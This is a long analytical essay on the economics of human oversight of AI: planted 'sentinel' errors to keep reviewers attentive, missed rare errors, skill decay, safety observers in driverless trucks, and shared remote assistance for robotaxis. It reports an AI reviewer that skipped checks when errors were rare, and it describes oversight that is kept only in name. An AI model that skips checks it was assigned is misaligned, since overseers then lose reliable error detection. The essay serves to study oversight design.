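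To pay the batch bonus, the firm has to find out whether all 1,000 items were correct, which is easy if suppliers complain about wrong payments but hard if errors stay hidden for years. A careful reviewer also loses the bonus nearly one time in five through bad luck, and a reviewer who learns of an error early in the batch has no reason to read the rest. So the price of attention need not rise sharply for a firm that learns of its errors quickly, but the paradox is a serious problem for other firms.

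### Planting errors on purpose

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to plant errors. For a small share of items, which they call sentinel tasks, the firm deliberately shows the reviewer a wrong AI output and pays a bonus if the reviewer corrects it. If r is the share of items with a planted error, effort pays when

b × r × q ≥ c

The bonus needed no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. In the example, if one item in twenty carries a planted error, a $10 bonus is enough whether the AI fails once in a hundred items or once in a million. The bonuses average 40 cents per item, equal to the reviewer's cost of effort.

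Planting errors has other costs. Someone has to construct each error and confirm the right answer, and the firm must remove any that the reviewer misses. The reviewer also spends a twentieth of the working day on items whose answers the firm already knows. Suppose each planted error costs $5 to construct, or 25 cents per item reviewed. Even if the bonus came out of the reviewer's existing pay, adding 25 cents to the $1 check in the fixed-cost model would make the firm close its review desk at an error rate of about 0.93 percent instead of 0.82 percent. The software and the stock of planted errors would also add to the fixed cost, so small desks may find planting hard to afford, even though it keeps reviewers attentive.

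The firm can make planted errors by altering correct outputs or by reusing genuine AI mistakes that people corrected earlier. Altered outputs are easy to produce in bulk, but reviewers may learn to recognise them and check nothing else. Genuine mistakes are much harder to recognise as plants, but the firm needs a stock of them, and a better AI makes fewer new ones. Yin and colleagues argue that the incentive remains as long as reviewers can't identify planted errors with certainty. They also think an easily corrected plant does little harm if finding it takes the same careful reading as finding a real error.

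Combined with a rule for choosing which items people should label, the scheme reduced the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80 percent in a test on opinion survey data and 70 percent in a test on data from a protein study. But the reviewers were simulated and responded to bonuses exactly as the theory assumes, so the savings with real people could be much smaller.

### Missing rare errors while trying to find them

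People also miss rare things when they are trying to find them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the classic experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, describes similar increases across many tasks, from about 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent. When targets are rare, people can mostly still tell a target from a distractor, but they demand more evidence before they report one and may also give up the search sooner.

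If the rarity of errors lowered the catch rate in the invoice example from 80 to 60 percent, the firm would close its desk when the error rate fell to about 1.09 percent instead of 0.82 percent, because each $1 check would prevent less damage.

Higher pay may not solve this. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but rarity affected their performance more than reward did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce how often people miss rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

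A more recent experiment gives better support for planting. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Each student completed 250 ordinary trials twice, once with 50 extra trials added and once without. Ten percent of the ordinary trials contained a target. About half the students got extra trials that all contained a target and were scattered among the ordinary ones. The rest got theirs in a single block in the middle, with a target in half of them. After each extra trial, the screen showed whether there had been a target. Both methods raised detection in the ordinary trials without raising false alarms, which stayed below 2.2 percent. Students took about 8 percent longer to decide that a display contained no target.

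In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Eye tracking showed that students looked more readily at items that resembled the planted targets but didn't inspect more items overall, which may explain the result. This dependence is a serious limitation for AI oversight, because a new model may make kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought to plant. The scattered method also used many planted targets, two for every real one.

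Airports already use a similar method. Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of weapons or explosives to X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener immediately afterwards. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. A second screener is expensive, so inserting known cases could still be worthwhile where a firm can afford only one.

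It is hard to know how well these findings carry over to people who review AI output. Searching for a letter among twelve shapes has little in common with reading a contract or a computer program. Most laboratory targets are also far more common than errors in a good AI system, because an experiment with targets in 0.1 percent of trials would need thousands of trials to produce a handful of them. The effect can also depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite studies of road hazards, blood cells and face matching in which it appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and began to count borderline cases as targets. Reviewers of AI output often learn of their mistakes late or never, so some of them may raise too many objections instead of too few.

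### Evidence from people working with AI

The closest field evidence comes from recruitment. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each for a software job. They judged only the applicants' mathematical ability, for which test scores existed. Some recruiters had no AI, while others received recommendations from a perfect AI, a good one or a weaker one, and knew which they had. Recruiters with the good AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendation more often and judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker AI. This result came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

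These AIs made far more errors than the systems for which the paradox should be most severe. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) reports that the weaker one was right 75 percent of the time. In Dell'Acqua's own model, joint accuracy falls as the AI improves and people stop trying, but then rises again because a nearly perfect AI needs no help. A firm whose AI has reached that stage may be right to remove its reviewers.

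Other studies complicate the view that people trust the machine too much. A review passage in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they worked manually, so an unreliable machine doesn't fully restore attention. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and colleagues of hundreds of radiologists, whose main fault was giving the AI too little weight. The AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them, yet radiologists with access to it did about as well as those without it.

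AI reviewers also check less when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* told an AI reviewer the error rate and set prices that made checking every line worthwhile only when that rate was above 4.5 percent. In 96 percent of reviews, the AI looked up either all nine lines or none, and it switched from none to all at an error rate between 2 and 5 percent. Whenever a lookup exposed a wrong figure, the AI corrected it. It missed errors because it decided not to look, whereas people in the search experiments missed targets on the screen in front of them. A firm can change that decision by rewriting the AI's instructions, which costs far less than a $50 bonus.

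### Keeping the skill to intervene

An attentive reviewer also needs the skill to recognise a mistake. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, calculates what share of cases people must work through themselves, instead of merely approving, to keep their skill constant:

h = g / (f × p + g)

Here p is the AI's failure rate, f is how fast people learn from its failures, and g is how fast they forget. People gain skill at a rate of f × p on the share h that they work through, and lose it at a rate of g on the rest. The formula balances this gain and loss.

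For radiology, Bauer assumes a failure rate of 10 percent and calculates that people must work through 92 percent of cases. This implies that g is about 1.15 times f, since 1.15 / (0.10 + 1.15) = 0.92. With the same rates of learning and forgetting, people would have to work through about 99 percent of cases if the AI failed 1 percent of the time. For software development, with an assumed failure rate of 30 percent, the share is 75 percent.

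If these numbers were right, partial automation would save very little in radiology. A hospital would have to keep its radiologists working on 92 percent of cases so that they could supervise the AI on the other 8 percent. Much like a firm with high fixed costs, it would have to choose between keeping people on almost every case and accepting that they could no longer catch the machine's mistakes.

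But the formula assumes that people learn only when the AI fails. Radiologists also learn from ordinary scans, colleagues and collections of old cases. If every case they worked through taught them as much as a failure does, p would disappear from the formula and the required share would be about 53 percent, however good the AI became. Planted errors and simulators would also provide practice. The tendency Bauer describes seems plausible, but the 92 percent figure is an illustration and shouldn't guide staffing.

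An observational study of colonoscopy that Bauer cites provides some direct evidence of skill loss. In examinations done without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, 28.4 percent of the time before they had worked with AI and 22.4 percent of the time afterwards. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 procedures. Other researchers dispute that the AI caused the decline, and the journal has published a correction.

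### Removing reviewers or keeping them in name

The incentive problem first leads reviewers on a fixed wage to stop reading, and doesn't by itself lead a firm to dismiss anyone. At an error rate of 0.8 percent, the desk in the invoice example would cost about $1.1 million a year, and it would prevent no damage if its reviewers approved everything unread. A firm that knew this would either pay for real attention or close the desk.

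Many firms probably don't know whether their reviewers are paying attention. When the machine gets 0.8 percent of invoices wrong, the desk checks only the riskiest 61 percent, which contain about 85 percent of the errors. Attentive reviewers would catch four fifths of the errors in the invoices they check, leaving about 99.7 percent of all finished invoices correct. With careless reviewers who catch none, 99.2 percent would be correct. A manager would have to recheck a few thousand invoices to tell the difference reliably. Planting twenty errors in the invoices under review would reveal it much sooner, since an attentive reviewer would catch about sixteen and a careless one none.

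Clients also can't easily tell from a finished load calculation whether the engineer who signed it could have caught the AI's mistake, as Bauer points out. If a customer, an insurer or a law requires a signature, the firm can supply it most cheaply by using a reviewer who signs quickly. Nominal review can therefore last for years where outsiders require a human reviewer, but other firms have little reason to keep paying for one.

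Higher pay for attention doesn't always reduce employment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds the same free-riding problem in a model of investment projects. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed when the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay more to prevent shirking. But AI can also direct more capital to these workers, and both their pay and the demand for them can rise.

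Spending less effort on each item does not always reduce total performance. In Qi and Wang's model (*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026), people who judge the AI accurately spend less effort on each project but complete more projects, so total performance rises as the AI improves. It can fall only when people overrate the AI. A firm whose reviewers do so may gain more by telling them the true error rate than by paying them more.

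The best alternative to removing supervisors or keeping review in name only is to give people fewer items that are more likely to contain errors. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people put in less effort when the AI is confident. The best policy in their study automated the confident cases and left the uncertain ones to people. Bastani and Cachon similarly conclude that an AI with predictable weaknesses is easier to supervise than one that is equally reliable at everything.

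Suppose the invoice system makes errors in 0.8 percent of items and all of them fall in the riskiest tenth. Reviewers who see only that tenth face an error rate of 8 percent, and the necessary bonus falls from $62.50 to $6.25 per item. The higher error rate also keeps reviewers alert and gives them more practice at finding errors. This works only if the AI's confidence reliably predicts its mistakes. To find the errors it makes confidently, the firm still has to sample the remaining nine tenths, where a reviewer may go through thousands of correct invoices before finding an error.

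## Trucks: the person in the cab

A person who is meant to take over a self-driving truck has to ride for the whole trip, because nobody knows beforehand where a tyre will burst or a car will swerve. A trucking firm therefore can't assign people only to the dangerous miles, the way an invoice firm can give its reviewers only the documents most likely to be wrong. Several American companies, operating mostly on Texas highways, are now choosing whether to keep a person in the cab.

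### Three ways to run the same truck

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research organisation, surveys carriers' costs every year. The average truck cost $2.336 a mile to run in 2025, the highest figure ATRI (2026) has recorded. The driver's wages and benefits made up $1.028 of that, or 44 percent, according to FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports*. Trucks averaged 85,991 miles that year, according to ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), so a typical truck cost about $200,900 to run, including about $88,400 for its driver.

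The price of an automated driver is less certain. Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company that runs automated trucks in Texas, hopes to charge carriers that buy and manage their own trucks more than $0.85 a mile for its driving system and related services, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光*, 2026). The table is based on $0.85 a mile and the assumption that a safety observer, who rides along to watch the system, costs as much as a driver.

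| Cost per mile | Driver, no automation | Automated system and observer | Automated system, nobody aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $0.818 | $0.818 | $0 |
| Benefits | $0.210 | $0.210 | $0 |
| Automated driver | $0 | $0.850 | $0.850 |
| Fuel | $0.482 | $0.482 | $0.482 |
| Truck and trailer | $0.404 | $0.404 | $0.404 |
| Repair and maintenance | $0.215 | $0.215 | $0.215 |
| Insurance premiums | $0.106 | $0.106 | $0.106 |
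| Tyres | $0.050 | $0.050 | $0.050 |
| Tolls | $0.043 | $0.043 | $0.043 |
| Other | $0.008 | $0.008 | $0.008 |
| Total | $2.336 | $3.186 | $2.158 |

The truck with an observer costs 36 percent more than an ordinary truck, while the one with nobody in the cab costs about 8 percent less. To break even with an ordinary truck, the observer could cost at most 17.8 cents a mile, about a sixth of a driver's pay. One person watching six trucks at once would meet that target, but that can't be done from inside one of the trucks.

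The saving from an empty cab is probably a little smaller than 17.8 cents, since drivers also refuel, inspect the truck and couple trailers, and someone else would have to do that work. But truckload carriers had operating margins below 1 percent in 2025, or roughly $2,000 a year per truck, so the $15,300 or so saved by an empty cab would still matter. A carrier on those margins could not afford to keep an $88,400 observer as a precaution.

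If an unsupervised automated truck did as much crash damage as a human-driven one, an observer who prevented all of it would save the carrier much less than the observer's wage. According to ATRI, fleets with more than 1,000 trucks spend 7.6 cents a mile on insurance premiums, 5.4 cents on deductibles and self-insured losses, and 3.6 cents on litigation, for a total of 16.6 cents. The observer costs $1.028 a mile, so the automated truck's crashes would have to cost about six times as much as a human-driven truck's before even a perfect observer was worth the wage.

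This calculation leaves out external harm, because a carrier may pay much less after a crash than the victims lose. It also leaves out the risk to the developer's business. A company with twenty automated trucks might lose its customers and investors after a bad crash that a carrier with a thousand trucks can survive. I think this explains why developers put people in the cab during testing even though the per-mile calculation doesn't justify the wage.

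### The hours a driver can't work

A truck with no one in the cab can also run for longer. A driver in the United States may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, and must then take 10 hours off. Most trucks are parked during that time.

Aurora's route from Fort Worth to El Paso is about 600 miles, and Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) describes a planned extension of another 400 miles to Phoenix. At an average of 60 miles an hour, the full thousand miles takes about 17 hours of driving. A single driver would need about 27 hours, including a 10-hour rest. An observer has to sleep too, so a firm that kept one aboard would lose most of the time saved by automation unless it changed observers along the way or sent two.

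Aurora (2025) told investors that its busiest truck had covered nearly 18,000 miles in one month and that its trucks could run twice the industry's average yearly mileage. Its revenue plans seem to depend on that mileage. When it provides the whole freight service itself, it expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year at a little over $2 a mile, which is almost 200,000 miles per truck.

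The value of the extra hours depends on how trucks wear out. If a truck lasted as many years at twice the mileage, its cost per mile would halve, saving another 20 cents. Trucks also wear out with distance, so the saving is between zero and 20 cents. At 20 cents, the extra hours would be worth slightly more than the 17.8 cents saved by replacing the driver with software.

Carriers can already gain these hours by putting two drivers in one cab to take turns sleeping, but they then pay a driver for every mile, so the wage per mile doesn't fall. The limit applies to people, not trucks, and fleet software already reflects this. AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, a news digest, describes a new logging tool from the company Samsara that records automated stretches of a trip without assigning the hours to any driver.

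### How Aurora removed its observer twice

Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in April 2025, with an observer riding in the back on some trips. Within weeks Paccar, which makes the Peterbilt trucks Aurora was using, asked for a person in the driver's seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (2025), Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, agreed to the request but maintained that the company's tests showed no need for it. He added that the person in the seat would only observe, and that the automated system would still do all the driving, including pulling over if something went wrong.

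An observer who isn't allowed to drive can do very little to change what the truck does, so Aurora was paying for a person in each cab without getting much supervision. Paccar had some reason to ask for an observer, because its name was on the truck and it could have been responsible if a prototype part failed. Since it didn't pay the observer, it had no financial reason to stop asking.

Aurora responded by announcing, in its 2025 call with investors, a new fleet that could run without the observer its partner had requested. Aurora (2026) identified the model as the International LT and planned to launch it in the second quarter of 2026. Aurora bought the trucks itself and hired Roush Industries, an engineering company, to install Aurora's system in them. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported that they entered service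 in July, slightly late.

A few days later, on 28 July, Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, said the company had "no plans to take the driver out at this point in time". Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026) notes one exception, for Peterbilt trucks that run on private oilfield roads with another company's system. Paccar and Aurora still plan to install Aurora's third-generation hardware on Paccar's assembly lines, so Paccar may keep the driver only until it has a truck designed to run without one.

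Aurora had 25 trucks operating at the end of July. Urmson said "a handful" of them were the new Internationals, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026) reports that by September Aurora's trucks had covered more than half a million miles since the launch, and that the company was still aiming for 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. So by late 2026, a small number of trucks were running on public highways with nobody aboard.

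Aurora has driven far fewer miles with nobody in the cab than it reports as driverless. It calls a trip driverless if its system is responsible for the driving, even when an observer is sitting behind the wheel. By January 2026, six months before the new trucks arrived, it had already counted 250,000 driverless miles, and nearly all of those must have had an observer aboard.

The safety record is also too short to show whether the observer was needed. Aurora reported no collisions caused by its system in those first 250,000 miles, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one every 83,000 miles, or roughly one per truck per year at the industry's average mileage. Most collisions are minor, and serious ones are rare enough that the company would need many millions of miles to compare its trucks with human drivers.

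The observer's wage probably didn't matter much in Aurora's decision in 2026. Twenty observers at average driver pay would cost about $1.8 million a year, and Aurora spent $211 million on research and development in the second quarter alone. The new trucks also carried hardware that Aurora expected to cost less than half as much as the old hardware, and they gave the company more capacity while its partners prepared their own models.

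The observer's wage matters when Aurora tries to sell the system. Hirschbach Motor Lines, a carrier, plans to put 500 Aurora trucks into service in 2027 and 2028 under a preliminary agreement. Observers for 500 trucks would cost about $44 million a year at ordinary mileage and twice as much at the mileage Aurora expects. No carrier would have a commercial reason to pay 85 cents a mile for the software plus $1.028 a mile for a person to observe it.

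### Kodiak, Bot Auto and the law

Kodiak AI, a rival developer, started by removing people from trucks on private roads. Atlas Energy Solutions has used Kodiak-equipped trucks with no one aboard since December 2024 in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico. By June 2026 Kodiak had equipped 35 Atlas trucks, which had done more than 40,000 hours of paid driverless work. A mistake on a private road is less likely to hurt a stranger, so starting there makes sense for the public as well as for Kodiak.

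Kodiak still had an observer aboard its trucks on the highway between Dallas and Houston in the autumn of 2026. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) describes the company's plan to remove that observer by the end of the year. Kodiak said its trucks were completing the 219-mile route without the observer taking control. It was also preparing a safety case, which is its argument that the truck can operate safely without a person on a defined route. By its own measure, 93 percent of the claims and evidence in that case were materially complete.

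Kodiak has hauled freight on this route with safety drivers since 2019 and has covered more than 3.5 million automated miles. Those seven years were a test programme, so they don't show that partial automation can last. At 2025 rates, drivers for all those miles would have cost only about $3.6 million. Fisher (2026), in *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight*, reported that on 1 December 2026 the company was still approaching its first driverless highway service. It already had an agreement with DTL Transport to deploy 75 driverless trucks, which Guthrie (2026), in *Kodiak announces historic order for driverless trucks*, called historic.

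Bot Auto, another company operating in Texas, reports that its driverless truck costs $1.89 a mile, against $2.26 for a human-driven one. That saving of 16 percent is twice the saving in the table, but the $1.89 is the company's own figure, and how it compares with $2.26 depends on whether it includes remote staff and development costs. The $2.26 matches the 2024 national average in Oregon Trucking Association's *ATRI's Latest Operational Costs of Trucking Analysis* (2025), so Bot Auto seems to be comparing its truck with an average across many kinds of freight and distance. A human-driven truck on the same route could cost more or less. Still, adding an observer at about a dollar a mile would raise Bot Auto's cost to roughly $2.90, more than the human-driven truck, so the choice is between a driver and an empty cab at Bot Auto's prices as well as Aurora's.

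In Texas, the law has mostly left this choice to the companies. Since 2026, operators of commercial automated vehicles there have needed authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, but an authorised truck may run with no one in the cab. No federal rule has stopped Aurora from running trucks this way.

California moved later. It issued its first permits to test heavy automated trucks in August 2026, to Aurora and Kodiak. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, notes that this came days after the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed. The suit is against the state's motor vehicle department, as Lockridge (2026), in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, explains. If the union wins, a truck from Texas could still drive itself to the Arizona side of the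 border, but a human driver would have to take the load from there. (Laws that require a crew are a separate policy question, and railways have more experience with them.)

### Why a standby driver doesn't pay

A cheaper system might drive most of the way and hand control to a person when it meets something difficult. Engineers call this conditional automation, or level 3 on the industry's scale. At level 4, the system needs no person as long as it stays within set conditions, such as certain roads and weather. Aurora and Kodiak are building level 4 systems, although level 3 is technically easier.

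At level 3, the carrier still pays the driver, so other savings must justify the software's price. Even if the software cut fuel use by a tenth and halved a large fleet's crash costs, it would save about 13 cents a mile, less than a sixth of what Aurora hopes to charge. Carriers do buy driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking, for savings like these, but companies can sell those features without building a complete automated driver.

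Standby driving is also a bad job, since people can watch attentively for only half an hour by Bainbridge's estimate, and a driving day lasts 11 hours. The limit on driving hours still applies, because a driver who must be ready to take over can't sleep.

A truck that could safely let its driver sleep would be more attractive, because one person could accompany it for twice the distance. That would halve the driver's cost to about 51 cents a mile and save up to 20 cents a mile on equipment. With software at 85 cents a mile, the total would be at least $2.47, still more than for an ordinary truck. If the software cost less than about 72 cents a mile, the truck could cost less to run than an ordinary one. But a system that lets the driver sleep on the highway doesn't need the driver there, so the carrier could save more by leaving the person at the terminal.

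Whether carriers keep a driver in the cab also depends on which hours they must pay for. Viscelli (2020), in *Will Robotic Trucks Be "Sweatshops on Wheels"?*, argues that existing policy on truckers' hours and pay will decide what kind of automated truck succeeds. Disputed questions include how to count working time and whether drivers must earn the minimum wage for hours when they are at work but not driving. If carriers didn't have to pay drivers while the truck drove itself, keeping a driver would be much cheaper, and partial automation would survive because drivers bore its cost in unpaid time.

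### Handing over at the edge of town

Transfer hubs are a more promising compromise. A local driver takes the trailer from the warehouse to a yard beside the highway, an automated truck hauls it to another yard several hundred miles away, and a second local driver delivers it. The carrier pays nobody for the highway stretch, only the local drivers who handle the difficult streets at each end. Those drivers can do several trips a day and sleep at home.

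Whether this pays depends on the distance. As an example with invented local times and wages, if each local leg takes an hour and a half, including the handover, at $45 an hour, the two legs cost $135. A long-distance driver who covered the same 40 local miles at the average rate would cost about $41, so the hubs add $94 to the trip. The automated truck saves 17.8 cents on each highway mile, so it has to travel about 530 highway miles to recover the $94.

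On Kodiak's 219-mile route, the automated truck would save only $39, so using hubs would lose money. Hubs would roughly break even on the run from Fort Worth to El Paso and gain about $84 on the thousand-mile run to Phoenix. If the extra running hours were worth the full 20 cents a mile, the break-even distance would fall to about 250 miles, still longer than the run from Dallas to Houston. This may be one reason Kodiak has automated the surface streets at both ends of its route.

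Hubs are good evidence that partial automation of a trip can last, but much weaker evidence that partial oversight can, because the local drivers don't supervise a machine. They drive the first and last parts of the trip themselves, and the truck covers the highway with nobody aboard. Hubs get around the indivisible cost of a driver by dividing the trip into parts that need a driver throughout and a part that needs none.

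### Starsky's remote drivers

Starsky Robotics, a start-up co-founded by Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, tried to move each truck's driver from the cab to an office. In a post quoted in Isegoria's *True autonomy is worth almost nothing* (2022), Seltz-Axmacher argued that this captured most of the value of automation. By Starsky's model, a truck with its own full-time remote driver could earn a 42 percent profit margin, and full autonomy was hardly worth the extra effort.

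A driver in a cab is on duty for 14 hours but typically moves freight for only 7, because loading, unloading and breaks take up the rest. A remote driver whose truck stops at a warehouse can switch to another that is ready to leave. Starsky expected to get 11 hours of driving for the same $200 a day. Each remote driver still controlled only one truck at a time, but the company no longer had to pay a driver for the hours when a truck stood still.

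| Arrangement | Labour as a share of revenue | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in the cab | 25% | 8% |
| Remote driver for the whole trip | 16.5% | 42% |
| Remote driver for the first and last miles | 1.75% | 58% |
| No driver | 0% | Under 60% |

These are company projections, and the largest step in them is hard to explain by labour savings alone. Cutting labour from 25 to 16.5 percent of revenue would raise the margin from 8 to 16.5 percent. The other 26 points must come from other costs. Overhead was only 17 percent of revenue, so even eliminating it would leave 9 points to find in fuel and equipment. Longer running hours might supply those 9 points, but achieving both seems very optimistic.

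The last step is more reliable because it is simple. Once labour is down to 1.75 percent of revenue, removing it can add at most 1.75 points to the profit margin. Seltz-Axmacher valued automating surface streets and interchanges at about $600 per truck per year, though 1.75 percent of an average truck's revenue would be closer to $3,500. Neither sum would justify billions of dollars of research.

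This arithmetic is evidence against full removal, but weaker evidence than the headline suggests. Removing people entirely adds less than 2 points to a margin that is already 58 percent when they drive only the first and last miles. Replacing a remote driver who watches the whole trip with one who handles only those miles adds 16 points. By its own numbers, Starsky therefore had a strong reason to stop supervising the highway, where its trucks would spend 95 percent of their moving hours, but very little reason to remove people from the other 5 percent.

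ATRI's costs and Aurora's price give a similar result. A remote driver who worked 11 useful hours instead of 7 would cost about 65 cents a mile. Adding Aurora's 85 cents for software brings the truck to $2.81, well above the $2.34 for an ordinary one. To match that, Starsky's arrangement would have needed software at 37 cents a mile or less, which might have been feasible because a person was always there to help. If the remote driver handled only the ends of each trip, labour would fall to about 7 cents a mile and the total to $2.23. The carrier could keep a human for the hardest driving and still spend less than it does now.

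This form of partial oversight can last because the carrier shares each remote driver among many trucks, but it needs a fairly large fleet. A truck that moves 20 hours a day would need remote driving for about one of those hours, so it would take around 24 trucks to keep one remote driver's seat busy around the clock, even with perfect scheduling. The five trucks that Aurora had in October 2025 would have left the seat idle for 19 hours a day. Remote driving also still requires good automation, because the truck must be able to stop safely by itself if the signal fails.

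Starsky at first expected each remote driver to monitor between 10 and 30 trucks, according to Fortune (2017), after a demonstration in which a truck drove itself for about 85 percent of a 180-mile trip. It never had nearly that many trucks. Gizmodo reported that Starsky had three trucks and had driven nine miles of Florida highway with nobody aboard, which made it the first company to run an unmanned truck on a public highway.

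Starsky laid off more than 85 percent of its staff in November 2019 after failing to find new investment. The encyclopedia entry *Starsky Robotics* attributes that failure to investors' doubts about the finances of its freight business, and says the company later sold its patents on remote driving. Starsky closed in March 2020. In FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics ends remote truck experiment, shuts down operations*, Seltz-Axmacher blamed timing above all, along with a trucking recession and investors who preferred the promise of full AI. FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky's failure* adds that the company's emphasis on safety had not impressed investors.

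Seltz-Axmacher had an interest in defending the approach, and a company with three trucks could not show that a 42 percent margin was achievable. But Starsky's closure is poor evidence that remote drivers were too expensive. The company ran out of money before it had enough trucks to find out, and its investors were betting on a technology that would not need the drivers.

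## Robotaxis: one remote worker for many cars

Several robotaxi companies now have the large fleets that Starsky lacked. A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 3,000 in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Pony.ai, a Chinese rival, had 2,768 at the end of September, according to its quarterly results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese search company Baidu, covered 30 cities by October, according to Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026).

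Robotaxi companies have taken the driver out of the car but still employ people in offices to help when a car has trouble. One office worker can cover dozens of cars, so the companies don't have to choose, as a trucking firm does, between employing one driver per truck and employing none.

### Advising a car or driving it

The number of cars one worker can cover depends mainly on whether the worker drives them. Remote drivers like Starsky's can only switch vehicles between trips, so each moving truck still needs its own driver. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated a freight business in which 125 remote drivers replaced 250 drivers in cabs. This was a large saving, and finishing all the trips took 598 minutes instead of 560.

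In remote assistance, the car keeps driving itself and the worker only sends advice. For instance, a car that meets an unexpected road closure can stop and send the worker a proposed route for approval. The worker approves it or suggests another, and the car follows the route if its software finds no danger. The worker can then help a different car. Aurora's trucks use the same method. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that the company's remote specialists can't steer or brake, and that a truck pulls over if it gets no answer.

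Delay also matters less in remote assistance than in remote driving. Research cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's signals typically take 150 milliseconds each way to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to its centres in the Philippines, where about half its agents work. Because the agents don't steer, Waymo can hire them where wages are lower and the working day overlaps with the American night.

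But remote assistance is weaker oversight than an attentive person in the car. Waymo says its agents respond to requests rather than monitor cars continuously, and that the driving software can reject their advice. If the software makes a mistake with high confidence, such as misreading a junction, the car doesn't request help and the agent has no chance to correct it.

A company could also pay people to watch the whole fleet. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) distinguishes a fleet manager, who watches many vehicles for anything unusual, from a remote operator, who helps one vehicle at a time. It cites an argument that nobody can do both jobs at once, because understanding one car's situation takes too much attention. If that is right, a control centre with both roles needs at least two people on duty, however few cars it has.

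### How many workers a fleet needs

Suppose each car needs one minute of help an hour, at unpredictable times. The average workload R, measured in workers, is then the number of cars divided by 60. A fleet of 3,000 cars has an R of 50, but 50 workers would not be enough. Requests bunch together by chance, and workers who are always busy can never clear the backlog. The company needs a reserve, and queueing theory gives a simple rule for its size:

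workers = R + z × √R

A higher z means fewer delays. When z is about 1.4, roughly one request in ten has to wait. The reserve grows with the square root of the workload because some cars are often quiet when others are busy, so a fleet with a hundred times the workload needs a reserve only ten times as large.

For a more exact answer, call centres use the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. If c is the number of workers, then

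chance of waiting = A / (A + B)

A = (R^c / c!) × c / (c − R)

B = 1 + R + R²/2! + … + R^(c−1) / (c − 1)!

Thirty cars have an R of 0.5. With two workers, A is 0.167 and B is 1.5, so the chance of waiting is 10 percent. With one worker, it would be 50 percent. The table gives the results for four fleets, using the earlier invented cost of $250,000 a year for one position staffed around the clock.

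| Cars | Workload R | Workers on duty | Cars per worker | Chance of waiting | Yearly staff cost per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 1 | 5 | 8% | $50,000 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 2 | 15 | 10% | $16,700 |
| 300 | 5 | 9 | 33 | 8% | $7,500 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 12% | $5,000 |

A person in every car around the clock would cost $250,000 per car, so even the five-car fleet saves 80 percent by sharing a remote worker. In the largest fleet, sharing workers reduces the cost per car to a fiftieth of that $250,000. Further growth would save much less, because if each car needs a minute of attention an hour, one worker can cover at most 60 cars. Oversight for a fleet of 30,000 would still cost about $4,400 per car.

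*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) estimates how many remote workers a large American city would need if all its cars drove themselves, and finds a similar economy of scale. Los Angeles has about 2.1 times as many total miles driven as Minneapolis, but would need only about 1.8 times as many remote workers.

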